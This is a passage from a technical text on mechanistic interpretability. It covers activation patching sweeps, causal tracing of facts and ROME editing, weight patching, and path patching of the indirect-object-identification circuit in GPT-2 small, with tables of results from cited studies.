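A sweep can establish, often quite precisely, when information moves from one token to another. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) give an especially clear example in *Deneb-Vritra*, because they checked it with a second method. They studied Laya, a 28-layer network that picks one of several options for a given text. Each option has a name and a description, with a marker token in front, and the network produces one score at each marker. Users write the rule for choosing an option into its description, but if someone moves the names onto the wrong descriptions, Laya often chooses by the name rather than the description.

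The clean run had the original names, and the corrupted run had them swapped. The researchers patched either all the markers or the name tokens and measured how much of the correct description's lead this restored.

| Patched after layer | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Between layers 15 and 16, recovery at the markers more than doubles while recovery at the names drops by a third. On two held-out sets of questions, the shift from names to markers happens at the same layer but is less complete, with recovery at the markers rising from 0.14 to 0.70.

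The names are the changed words, so their curve should start at 1, but a patch needs names of the same length in both runs, and the researchers left the 14% that didn't match unpatched. The markers reach 1 by layer 24. This is a finding because two further layers mix all the tokens before Laya computes its scores, so the architecture doesn't force the markers to reach 1 within the 28 layers. The step formula is only approximate for Laya because its tokens attend in both directions, which lets other tokens attend to the patched markers.

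The second method blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 cut the share of questions on which the model followed the misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question or to the other options had almost no effect. Layer 16 mattered more than any other single layer but did not account for the whole effect. Several layers seem to read the name redundantly, which would also explain why the two recoveries at layer 15 add up to well over 1.

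At a token between the source and the last position, the endpoints of the sweep allow the patching effect to rise as information arrives and fall once later tokens have read it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied how models write a sentence of a requested length. Patching the token that names the unit of length began to have a strong effect at about layer 4 and stopped having one after layer 18. The paper concludes that the requested length reaches this token at about layer 4 and that later tokens last read it there at about layer 18.

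If the last-token curve reaches 1 and stays there, the sweep supports the claim that later attention brings in nothing that both differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. The model could still need attention to read material that the prompts share. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), a study of three-digit addition, raises this point about its own sweep and adds a control. The researchers switched off attention at every position from some layer onward. Accuracy collapsed if they started at layer 16 or earlier, but hardly changed if they started at layer 17 or later. This control showed that the model no longer needed attention from layer 17 onward, which the sweep alone could not establish.

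### Prompts that differ in two respects

An ordinary pair of prompts has two possible answers, so full recovery at the last token could mean that it holds the finished answer, or only some ingredient that later layers turn into the answer. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, got around this by letting both the question and the text differ. Suppose prompt 1 tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, while prompt 2 tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Copy the last token's state from prompt 1 into the run on prompt 2. The patched model could then give three sensible answers:

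- "Bob", if the state has brought nothing relevant with it;
- "London", if it has brought the finished answer;
- "Paris", if it has brought the request for a city, which the later layers then apply to the story in prompt 2.

The output must be "Bob" when we patch at the start of the network and "London" when we patch at the end, but the architecture doesn't require "Paris" to appear in between. If the model looked up the answer at the question's tokens and then merely copied it to the last token, the output would go directly from "Bob" to "London".

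In Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, patches before layer 13 left the answer to prompt 2 unchanged, and patches after layer 27 mostly gave the answer to prompt 1. Patches at layers 15 and 16 gave the combined answer as reliably as the model answers ordinary questions. So by those layers the last token held the request, but the model had not yet looked up the answer. Variengien and Winsor found the same pattern in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, covering 18 models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The pattern appeared even when one prompt had the question before the story and the other had it after.

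The combined answer went from absent to fully reliable between layers 14 and 15. The researchers suspect that the model works out most of the request earlier, at the question's tokens, rather than in a single layer, and that attention then passes the result to the last token. This is a sensible reading of the jump, since the sweep can't detect work that MLPs do at the question's tokens.

They also used this result to improve Pythia-12b's accuracy on prompts containing distracting text that made it answer wrongly. Patching in the request from a single trusted prompt raised its accuracy on these prompts from 15.5% to 97.5%.

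Other studies have used designs with more than two outcomes:

- *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), on models that take both images and text, counted which of five letters the patched model answered with. At one token, patching transferred the request up to layer 19 and a pointer to the answer at around layer 20. The pointer then showed up at a later token, a colon, in layers 23 to 29, and from layer 30 the colon carried the answer letter itself. An MLP can't change the outcome of a patch from one layer to the next, so each of these changes must involve attention.
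- *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied questions about days of the week, where the model has to add a number of days to a starting day. The answer appears at the last token at about layer 18, and the researchers asked whether the model computes it there or copies it from elsewhere. They found that the number reaches the last token at layer 15, ahead of the starting day. This favours computation at the last token, because a model that copied a finished answer would have no need to send the number first.
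- In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the clean prompt asked for the larger of 61 and 99, and the corrupted prompt for the larger of 61 and 12. After a patch at the last digit of the second number, the model answered 12, which is wrong for both prompts. The patch had transferred the fact that the second number was the larger one, but not its value.

### A late rise and the fixed endpoint

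Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, investigated why a model often uses a word it has been told to avoid. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris", both with and without an instruction to avoid that word. Rana then copied the residual stream from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, and recorded the change in the forbidden word's probability.

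In the first version of the paper, patches at layers 0 to 22 lowered this probability, and patches from layer 24 onward raised it by up to 0.07. Rana concluded that layers 23 to 27 cause the violations, and that their MLPs in particular push the model into using the word.

The fixed endpoints count against that reading. At layer 27, a patch at the position before the answer reproduces the output of the run without the instruction. Its effect therefore equals the word's probability without the instruction minus its probability with it, which you can compute without patching. A positive value there means that the instruction lowered the probability on average, but it doesn't show what layer 27 does.

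The curve was also wrong in the early layers. Both prompts have the same token just before the answer, so patching that position should do almost nothing in the first few layers, but the first version reports drops of 0.10 to 0.22 in layers 0 to 5. Rana later traced the problem to a bug in which the code reused a stored state that earlier patches had modified. The corrected curve is different, and is shown here separately for prompts where the model obeyed and prompts where it used the word anyway.

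| Layers patched | 0–17 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | under 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Model used the word | under 0.01 either way | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The values at the early layers are now zero, as they should be. The values at layer 27 again reflect the model's behaviour. Where the model obeyed, the instruction had lowered the word's probability by 0.38 on average, and where it failed, the instruction had raised it.

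The endpoints don't determine when the effect arrives, so its timing is informative. In the failures, the whole effect is in place by about layer 24, while in the successes most of it arrives in the last two layers. By the step formula, that late rise comes from attention. If the patch comes after layer 25, attention in layers 26 and 27 still reads the prompt with the instruction and pushes the word's probability back down. So when the model obeys, late attention seems to do much of the suppressing, which is nearly the reverse of the original claim that late layers drive violations. Some of the steepness may come from measuring probabilities, because the same change in a logit has a larger effect on a probability near one half than on one near zero.

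A separate measurement in Rana supports the same conclusion. It splits the forbidden word's logit into contributions from each sublayer, for prompts where the word was very likely without the instruction. At layer 27, attention lowers the logit by 1.18 when the model obeys and by 0.78 when it doesn't, while the MLP raises it by 9.66 when the model obeys and by 12.43 when it doesn't. The layer 27 MLP may therefore still contribute to the failures, but the evidence has to come from measurements like this one, because the patching curve would look the same whichever late MLP was responsible.

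## Causal tracing of facts and its failure to predict where edits work

Patching MLP outputs can detect what an MLP does, which a whole-state sweep can't. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used both methods to look for where a language model recalls facts, and called this causal tracing. They then edited the weights there, and the model's answers changed as intended. These results seemed to show where the model stores its facts. A year later, another group found that the traces are almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

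### Three runs and two sites

The main experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" ("Seattle"). In the clean run, the model gave the right word an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). This cut the probability to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the clean activations at one token, and recorded how many percentage points this added to the probability.

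They ran separate sweeps for the whole residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs.

| What they restored | Token | Average gain, in points | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state, layer 15 | Last of the subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last of the subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | 1.6 | 9% |
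| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

(An appendix gives 15.0% as the probability after the layer 15 patch, which would be a gain of 6.5 points instead of 8.7. The same appendix gives 15.0% for the MLP patch, where it does fit.)

Meng and colleagues expected to find the late site, which is at the last token of the prompt. Restoring that token's final state always recovers the full effect, as in any single-position sweep.

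The discovery was the early site, at the last token of the subject. The architecture forces the curve there to start at the effect of restoring one clean embedding while the rest of the name is still noisy, and to end at 0, but nothing forces it to peak in between. The rise to layer 15 has to come from attention, which brings in the earlier words of the name. Individual facts can depart from this pattern. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

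### What the MLP experiments add

The whole-state peak at layer 15 has two possible explanations. MLPs might recall "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle", or attention might pass only the name to later tokens, where the model looks up the city. The two toy models that square a digit differed in the same way and had identical whole-state curves. Patching the layer 1 MLP's output at the digit's position would distinguish the toy models, because recovery would be 1 for the model that squares the digit there and 0 for the one that squares it later.

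In GPT-2 XL, restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers at once, from four before the plotted layer to five after it. The peak at layer 17 therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. The wide window also blurs the curve. If only layer 17's MLP mattered, ten neighbouring points on the plot would be equally high.

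The gain from this window suggests that MLPs contribute to recall at the subject. It doesn't show that they are solely responsible, because their clean outputs also depend on earlier clean computation, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues tested the MLPs' role by restoring the whole state at the last subject token, as before, while holding that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast.

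So a low-layer state matters mainly because of how the MLPs above it process it, and most of that processing is complete by the higher layers. The ordinary whole-state sweep can't show this because it lets those MLPs run on the restored state. However, the frozen MLPs still add the outputs they computed for a noisy name, which may work against the restored state, so the experiment probably overstates how much the low layers depend on them.

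Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add memorized properties to it, and that attention later copies those properties to the last token. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

### Varying the noise, the measure and the window

Zhang and Nanda repeated this MLP sweep with both noise and swapped words. They also varied the measure and the window, and all three choices changed the results. For the swaps, they built 145 pairs of matching prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names, depending on the window.

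Part of this gap may be because the two corruptions remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so a patch between those prompts can reveal only information that differs between them. Noise also removes the information that the subject is a landmark, and restoring that alone could make city names more likely.

Zhang and Nanda also found some evidence in the IOI task for their suspicion that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name to the output normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. Swapping names preserves this pattern, with the two names exchanged. Adding noise to the repeated name makes the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct them recovers the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04), but only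 about half after noise (0.49). However, on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping gave more concentrated effects than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate.

The choice of measure affected which token looked important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
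|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the metric is probability, the last subject token clearly has the largest effect. When it is logit difference, that token barely leads if the prompt was corrupted by a swap, and it has less effect than the middle tokens combined if the prompt was corrupted with noise.

To test the effect of patching a window of layers together, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP separately and summed the effects of neighbouring layers. Under the original settings of noise and probability, joint patching gave a peak 1.40 times this sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave a weak peak at layer 15.

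The excess has two likely causes. If only one MLP output is clean, the next MLP still reads a mostly corrupted state and adds a corrupted output, which a wider window would overwrite. Several layers may also do something together that none can do alone. Measuring the effect in probabilities probably increases the excess in this experiment, because the same gain in a logit raises the probability more once it has started to rise. But the excess usually appeared with the other measures too.

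Much of the original result's sharpness comes from the method, though Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the result as an illusion. Corrupting with noise and patching wide windows of layers concentrate the effect in a band of layers, and measuring probabilities concentrates it on the last subject token.

### From tracing a fact to rewriting it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key vector $k$ into a value vector $v = Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

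1. It takes the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts, as the key $k_*$.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

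Here $C$ is a matrix that records which keys are common in ordinary text. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took such results to confirm that middle-layer MLPs store facts. Later editing methods also used traces to choose where to edit, including the same group's MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers.

### Edit success and tracing effect, fact by fact

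If a model stores a fact in the layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effect, edits should work best there. Earlier comparisons averaged over many facts, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

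At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest trace well outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits in the usual range still worked for these facts.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the layer, the tracing effect, or both.

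| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

These figures are less striking than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so facts varied little in ways that tracing could predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer.

In other experiments, Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, on five kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained less of the variance here, 58.5% on average, but adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 points. The link was clearest when they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, a task that has little practical use but uses the same input as causal tracing. They also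 found no useful relation with a second model, a second dataset or other measures of success.

### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing identifies where the model's states carry information about a fact, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, and they add that it did help to pick out the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

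The two methods also insert different vectors. Tracing restores a vector that the model computed in the clean run. ROME searches for any vector that produces the new answer, including vectors the model would never compute. Such a vector can outweigh what other layers have added to the residual stream, which would explain why ROME still works at layer 25 of 28. Hase and colleagues sum up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A later section covers the proposal that rank-one edits act through dormant pathways.

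This is close to the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If it is right, an edit's success at some layer is poor evidence that the model had stored the fact there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with a different behaviour, truthfulness, when editing attention heads instead of MLPs. They first chose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B because a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones using those heads' outputs. A standard edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often did nothing.

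When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both sets came close to matching fine-tuning across all the heads. This weakened what had looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads were special. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found that five were each as effective alone, though none of these had stood out in the original search.

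### Choosing a layer after 2023

Researchers still use the editing methods that grew out of causal tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT rather than ROME because other studies report that models spread facts over several layers. Tracing also remains a standard way to choose which layer to edit, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) measured how much this practice can reduce editing performance. It edited facts with a refined version of ROME and compared the layer that tracing selects with two alternatives found by trying every layer. The table gives rewrite accuracy on WikiBio, the dataset with the largest gaps.

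| Model | Layer chosen by tracing | Best single layer for all facts | Best layer for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

On CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, choosing layers by tracing lowered GPT-2 XL's score much less, to 0.94 from 0.99 with the best single layer. Tracing also did better than random choice. The best layers varied between models but were largely the same across datasets. This agrees with the earlier finding that the choice of layer matters a great deal, while the trace of an individual fact adds little.

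Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found the early and late sites in two newer language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Diffusion models fill in masked words in any order, and every token can attend to every other. Park and Jo used noise, probabilities and ten-layer windows, so Zhang and Nanda's concerns apply to their traces too. But in the diffusion models they also deleted MLP outputs from ordinary runs, without adding noise. This ranked the layers in almost the same order as the traces did, with correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

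The traces predicted the best layers for editing in only one of these two models. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits still succeeded far beyond the layers with large tracing effects. The 0.98 correlation is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result because it compares layer averages, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing edits at different layers.

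Traces of single facts may also be unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a test with three prompts about the Eiffel Tower that should all lead to "Paris". The traced layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are weak evidence, and the last is vague enough to have other good completions. But if rewording often moves the traced layer this far, a single trace is a noisy measurement, and the noise alone would weaken its correlation with edit success.

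### Where information takes effect and which weights produce it

An activation patch can't show whether a component produced the information in its output or passed on what it had received. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases by patching weights. They compare a base model with a version of it further trained to follow instructions. They give both models the same prompt and copy one component's weights from the instruction-trained model into the base model.

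Suppose a component computes $f(x; w)$ from its input $x$ and weights $w$. An activation patch between the two models and a weight patch insert different outputs:

$$\text{activation patch: } f(x_{\text{trained}};\, w_{\text{trained}}) \qquad \text{weight patch: } f(x_{\text{base}};\, w_{\text{trained}})$$

If training didn't change this component's weights, the weight patch does nothing. The activation patch can still have a large effect, because changes elsewhere in the model affect the component's input.

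Sun and colleagues applied both patches to Llama models on tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. They first found a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction. They then scored each patch by how far it moved the base model's state towards the trained model's along that direction, rather than by the final text.

For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly highlighted attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly highlighted MLP neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model brought back little of the behaviour. Restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons produce the signal to follow the instruction, and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

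They also searched for the neurons that supply the most important heads, and these overlapped considerably with the neurons found by weight patching. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap averaged 35% over the top 20 heads. Some overlap was likely anyway, because both searches rely on the same weight changes.

Weight patching can also miss components that matter, because a component's new weights may help only when it receives the trained model's inputs as well. Patching that component alone would then show no effect. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output weights, so they would miss changes to a head's keys or values.

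The study is about instructions rather than facts, but the distinction also applies to causal tracing. A strong trace at the last subject token shows that restoring those activations helps bring back the answer, but not which weights supplied the information. For facts learned in pretraining, weight patching can't identify those weights without a matching model that lacks the facts.

Another option is to choose which parameters will store a piece of information before training the model on it. *LACUNA* (2026) is a testbed that does this for research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular material. Researchers can then check a localization method against the known location, without relying on another localization method or on whether an edit works.

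## Path patching and the circuit for indirect object identification

Patching a component changes everything that depends on it. If patching head A changes the answer's logit, the result doesn't show whether A affects that logit directly or supplies something that a later head, B, uses. A layer sweep shows even less, because it combines the outputs of all the components at a position. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary component patching can't distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A's output and amplifies it.

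Suppose A outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows how the model's output changes when we corrupt A everywhere or along only one route.

| Arrangement | A corrupted everywhere | Only the direct route | Only the route through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 4A, output = B | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| B = 3A, output = A + B | −4 | −1 | −3 |

The measurements in the last two columns come from path patching. Wang and colleagues developed it to find out how GPT-2 small does the IOI task, and researchers still use the resulting circuit to test other methods.

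### How path patching works

An attention head takes its query from the position where it writes, and its keys and values from the positions it can attend to. The match between the query and each key determines how much the head attends to that key's position, and the value there determines what the head copies. The receiver of a path patch can be any of these three inputs, or the final residual stream, which the model converts into logits.

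To measure the path from a sender to a receiver, Wang and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and cache all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value. Freeze every other attention head at its clean output, and let the MLPs and layer norms (the rescaling steps) recompute.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
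4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver run as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 stops the sender from affecting the receiver through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the patch measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

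This is a form of noising. The corrupted prompts have the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a bottle to", so no name appears twice. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and tested each of the 144 heads as the sender, at the final token. Only a few had a large direct effect. Corrupting heads 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, so they were called Name Movers. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed the states of name tokens through each head's value and output weights. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared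 with less than 20% for an average head. Corrupting heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these heads, called Negative Name Movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Path patching with the Name Movers' queries as the receiver helped explain why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects, and corrupting all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". These S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the final token to the second "John", and their output reduces the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name.

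Wang and colleagues then used the values of the S-Inhibition heads as the receiver and found heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate Token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John" and depend on Previous Token heads, which store information about the previous token at each position.

The full circuit has 26 heads, including eight Backup Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages over the three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The table shows how much of the difference remained when they also removed one group of heads from the circuit.

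| Heads | Position where they write | Logit difference without them |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token: 2.2, 4.11 | After the first "John" | 1.31 |
| Duplicate Token: 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | 0.97 |
| S-Inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final token | 0.24 |
| Name Mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final token | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Mover: 10.7, 11.10 | Final token | 4.07 |

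(The appendix with these values puts the whole circuit at 2.62, although 87% of 3.56 is 3.10.)

Removing the S-Inhibition heads almost eliminates the behaviour, while removing the Name Movers, which write the answer, weakens it far less because the backup heads remain.

To see what the S-Inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from other sentences. The heads carry two signals: which name is repeated, and where its first mention is. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both gave −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". (A later section covers a search for the position signal within a subspace.)

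### What a sweep would have shown

In the IOI sweep, recovery moves from the second "John" to the final token around layers 7 and 8. The S-Inhibition heads cause this shift, which is the only step of the circuit visible in the sweep.

The other steps don't show up in the curves because the paired prompts differ only in the second name. The Name Movers read mainly from "Mary" and the first "John", whose states are the same in both runs. Once the final token has its clean state, the Name Movers produce nearly the same output in the patched run as in the clean one, so the curve stays flat while they write the answer. The Duplicate Token heads also read from the first "John", so they don't change the curve at the second. The Previous Token heads write before the changed word, where recovery is always zero, yet removing those two heads halves the circuit's logit difference.

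Changing the names themselves reveals different steps. In Munigety's sweep with different names, the final token became active only at layers 10 and 11, which roughly matches the layers where the Name Movers bring in the name.

The first section also left open whether the model detects the repeat at the second "John" or sends the name on and detects the repeat at the final token. The circuit suggests that it does some of both, but mainly the first. The position signal, which comes from the heads that detect the repeat, has more than twice the effect of the name signal. Altering the position signal in the Duplicate Token and Induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop caused by altering it in the S-Inhibition heads.

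### AND gates, OR gates and the direction of the patch

Wang and colleagues corrupted heads in clean runs (noising). Restoring heads in corrupted runs (denoising) would have given a different list of heads. As the first section showed, noising misses a component if another can replace it, and denoising misses a component that depends on another.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the disagreement. Let $Y(m, r)$ be the output when the component has value $m$ and the rest of the model starts from prompt $r$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

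$$\underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)}_{\text{noising}} - \underbrace{\left[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\right]}_{\text{denoising}} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

The right-hand side is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model, which is zero if their effects add. For a component A that interacts only with B, it works out as follows.

| Output | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A | Interaction |
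|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (A + B) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both kinds of gate appear in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of denoising and noising every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Name Mover 9.9 behaves like one input of an OR gate. Denoising it adds 2.575 to the logit difference, more than denoising any other head, but noising it removes only 0.294, which ranks it 12th. Ranking heads by noising alone would therefore underrate its ability to restore the answer.

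The nine heads that detect the repeated name behave like inputs of an AND gate. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising, with an effect of just 0.020. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the signal that a name is repeated gives the Name Movers nothing useful to copy.

How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the corrupted prompts. The rank correlation between the two methods across heads was 0.509 with three-name prompts, which introduce new names, and 0.919 with prompts that swap the two original names. But with the swapped names, noising ranked all four Induction heads below the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with the three-name prompts. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the three-name prompts was only 0.15.

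Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched for the IOI circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then used the differences to classify the connections between components. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. The AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. This matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, where different stages depend on each other and heads within a stage have overlapping roles. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain additive connections that the denoising circuit left out, and the method will mislabel them AND.

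The Negative Name Movers fit neither gate. They have a positive interaction, as AND inputs do, but they lower the logit difference. Their positive interaction means they lower it less when the rest of the model starts from the clean prompt.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three Name Movers from the full model and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with the Name Movers removed and found that other heads now had larger direct effects on the logits. They called the eight strongest heads that had no other role Backup Name Movers. A patch on a Name Mover therefore measures its contribution minus any compensation from later heads.

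The compensation comes from several sources, and some of the eight heads supply little of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of noising head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the Name Movers were removed, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But the effects of three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers hardly changed. These three seem to do the same job all the time, and noising understates their effect even in the intact model.

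Another part comes from the Negative Name Movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the experimenters replaced the Name Movers' contribution to these heads' input, the heads attended about equally to both names. Removing a Name Mover therefore also reduces the suppression of the right answer.

Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. When they removed whole attention layers from the middle of the model during factual recall, later attention layers and MLPs restored about 70% of the lost logit. Heimersheim and Nanda find this figure somewhat reassuring,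 because the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible.

Averages hide a lot of variation, though. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text. Later components often compensated, but by amounts that varied widely from token to token, and removing a head that supported the right token sometimes raised that token's logit.

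Some of this repair comes from layer norm rather than a backup mechanism. Before the model computes its logits, layer norm divides the final state by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so layer norm divides by a smaller factor and the remaining contributions grow. If the correct token's logit is 15 and these contributions grow by 2%, the logit recovers by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure rough.

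Path patching to the logits avoids much of the problem because the other heads stay frozen and can't compensate. It measures the head's own contribution in the intact model, but doesn't predict the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda point out that when a head has a large direct effect and the model fully compensates for its removal, it is unclear which of the two measurements is the head's "true effect".

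### How many paths there are

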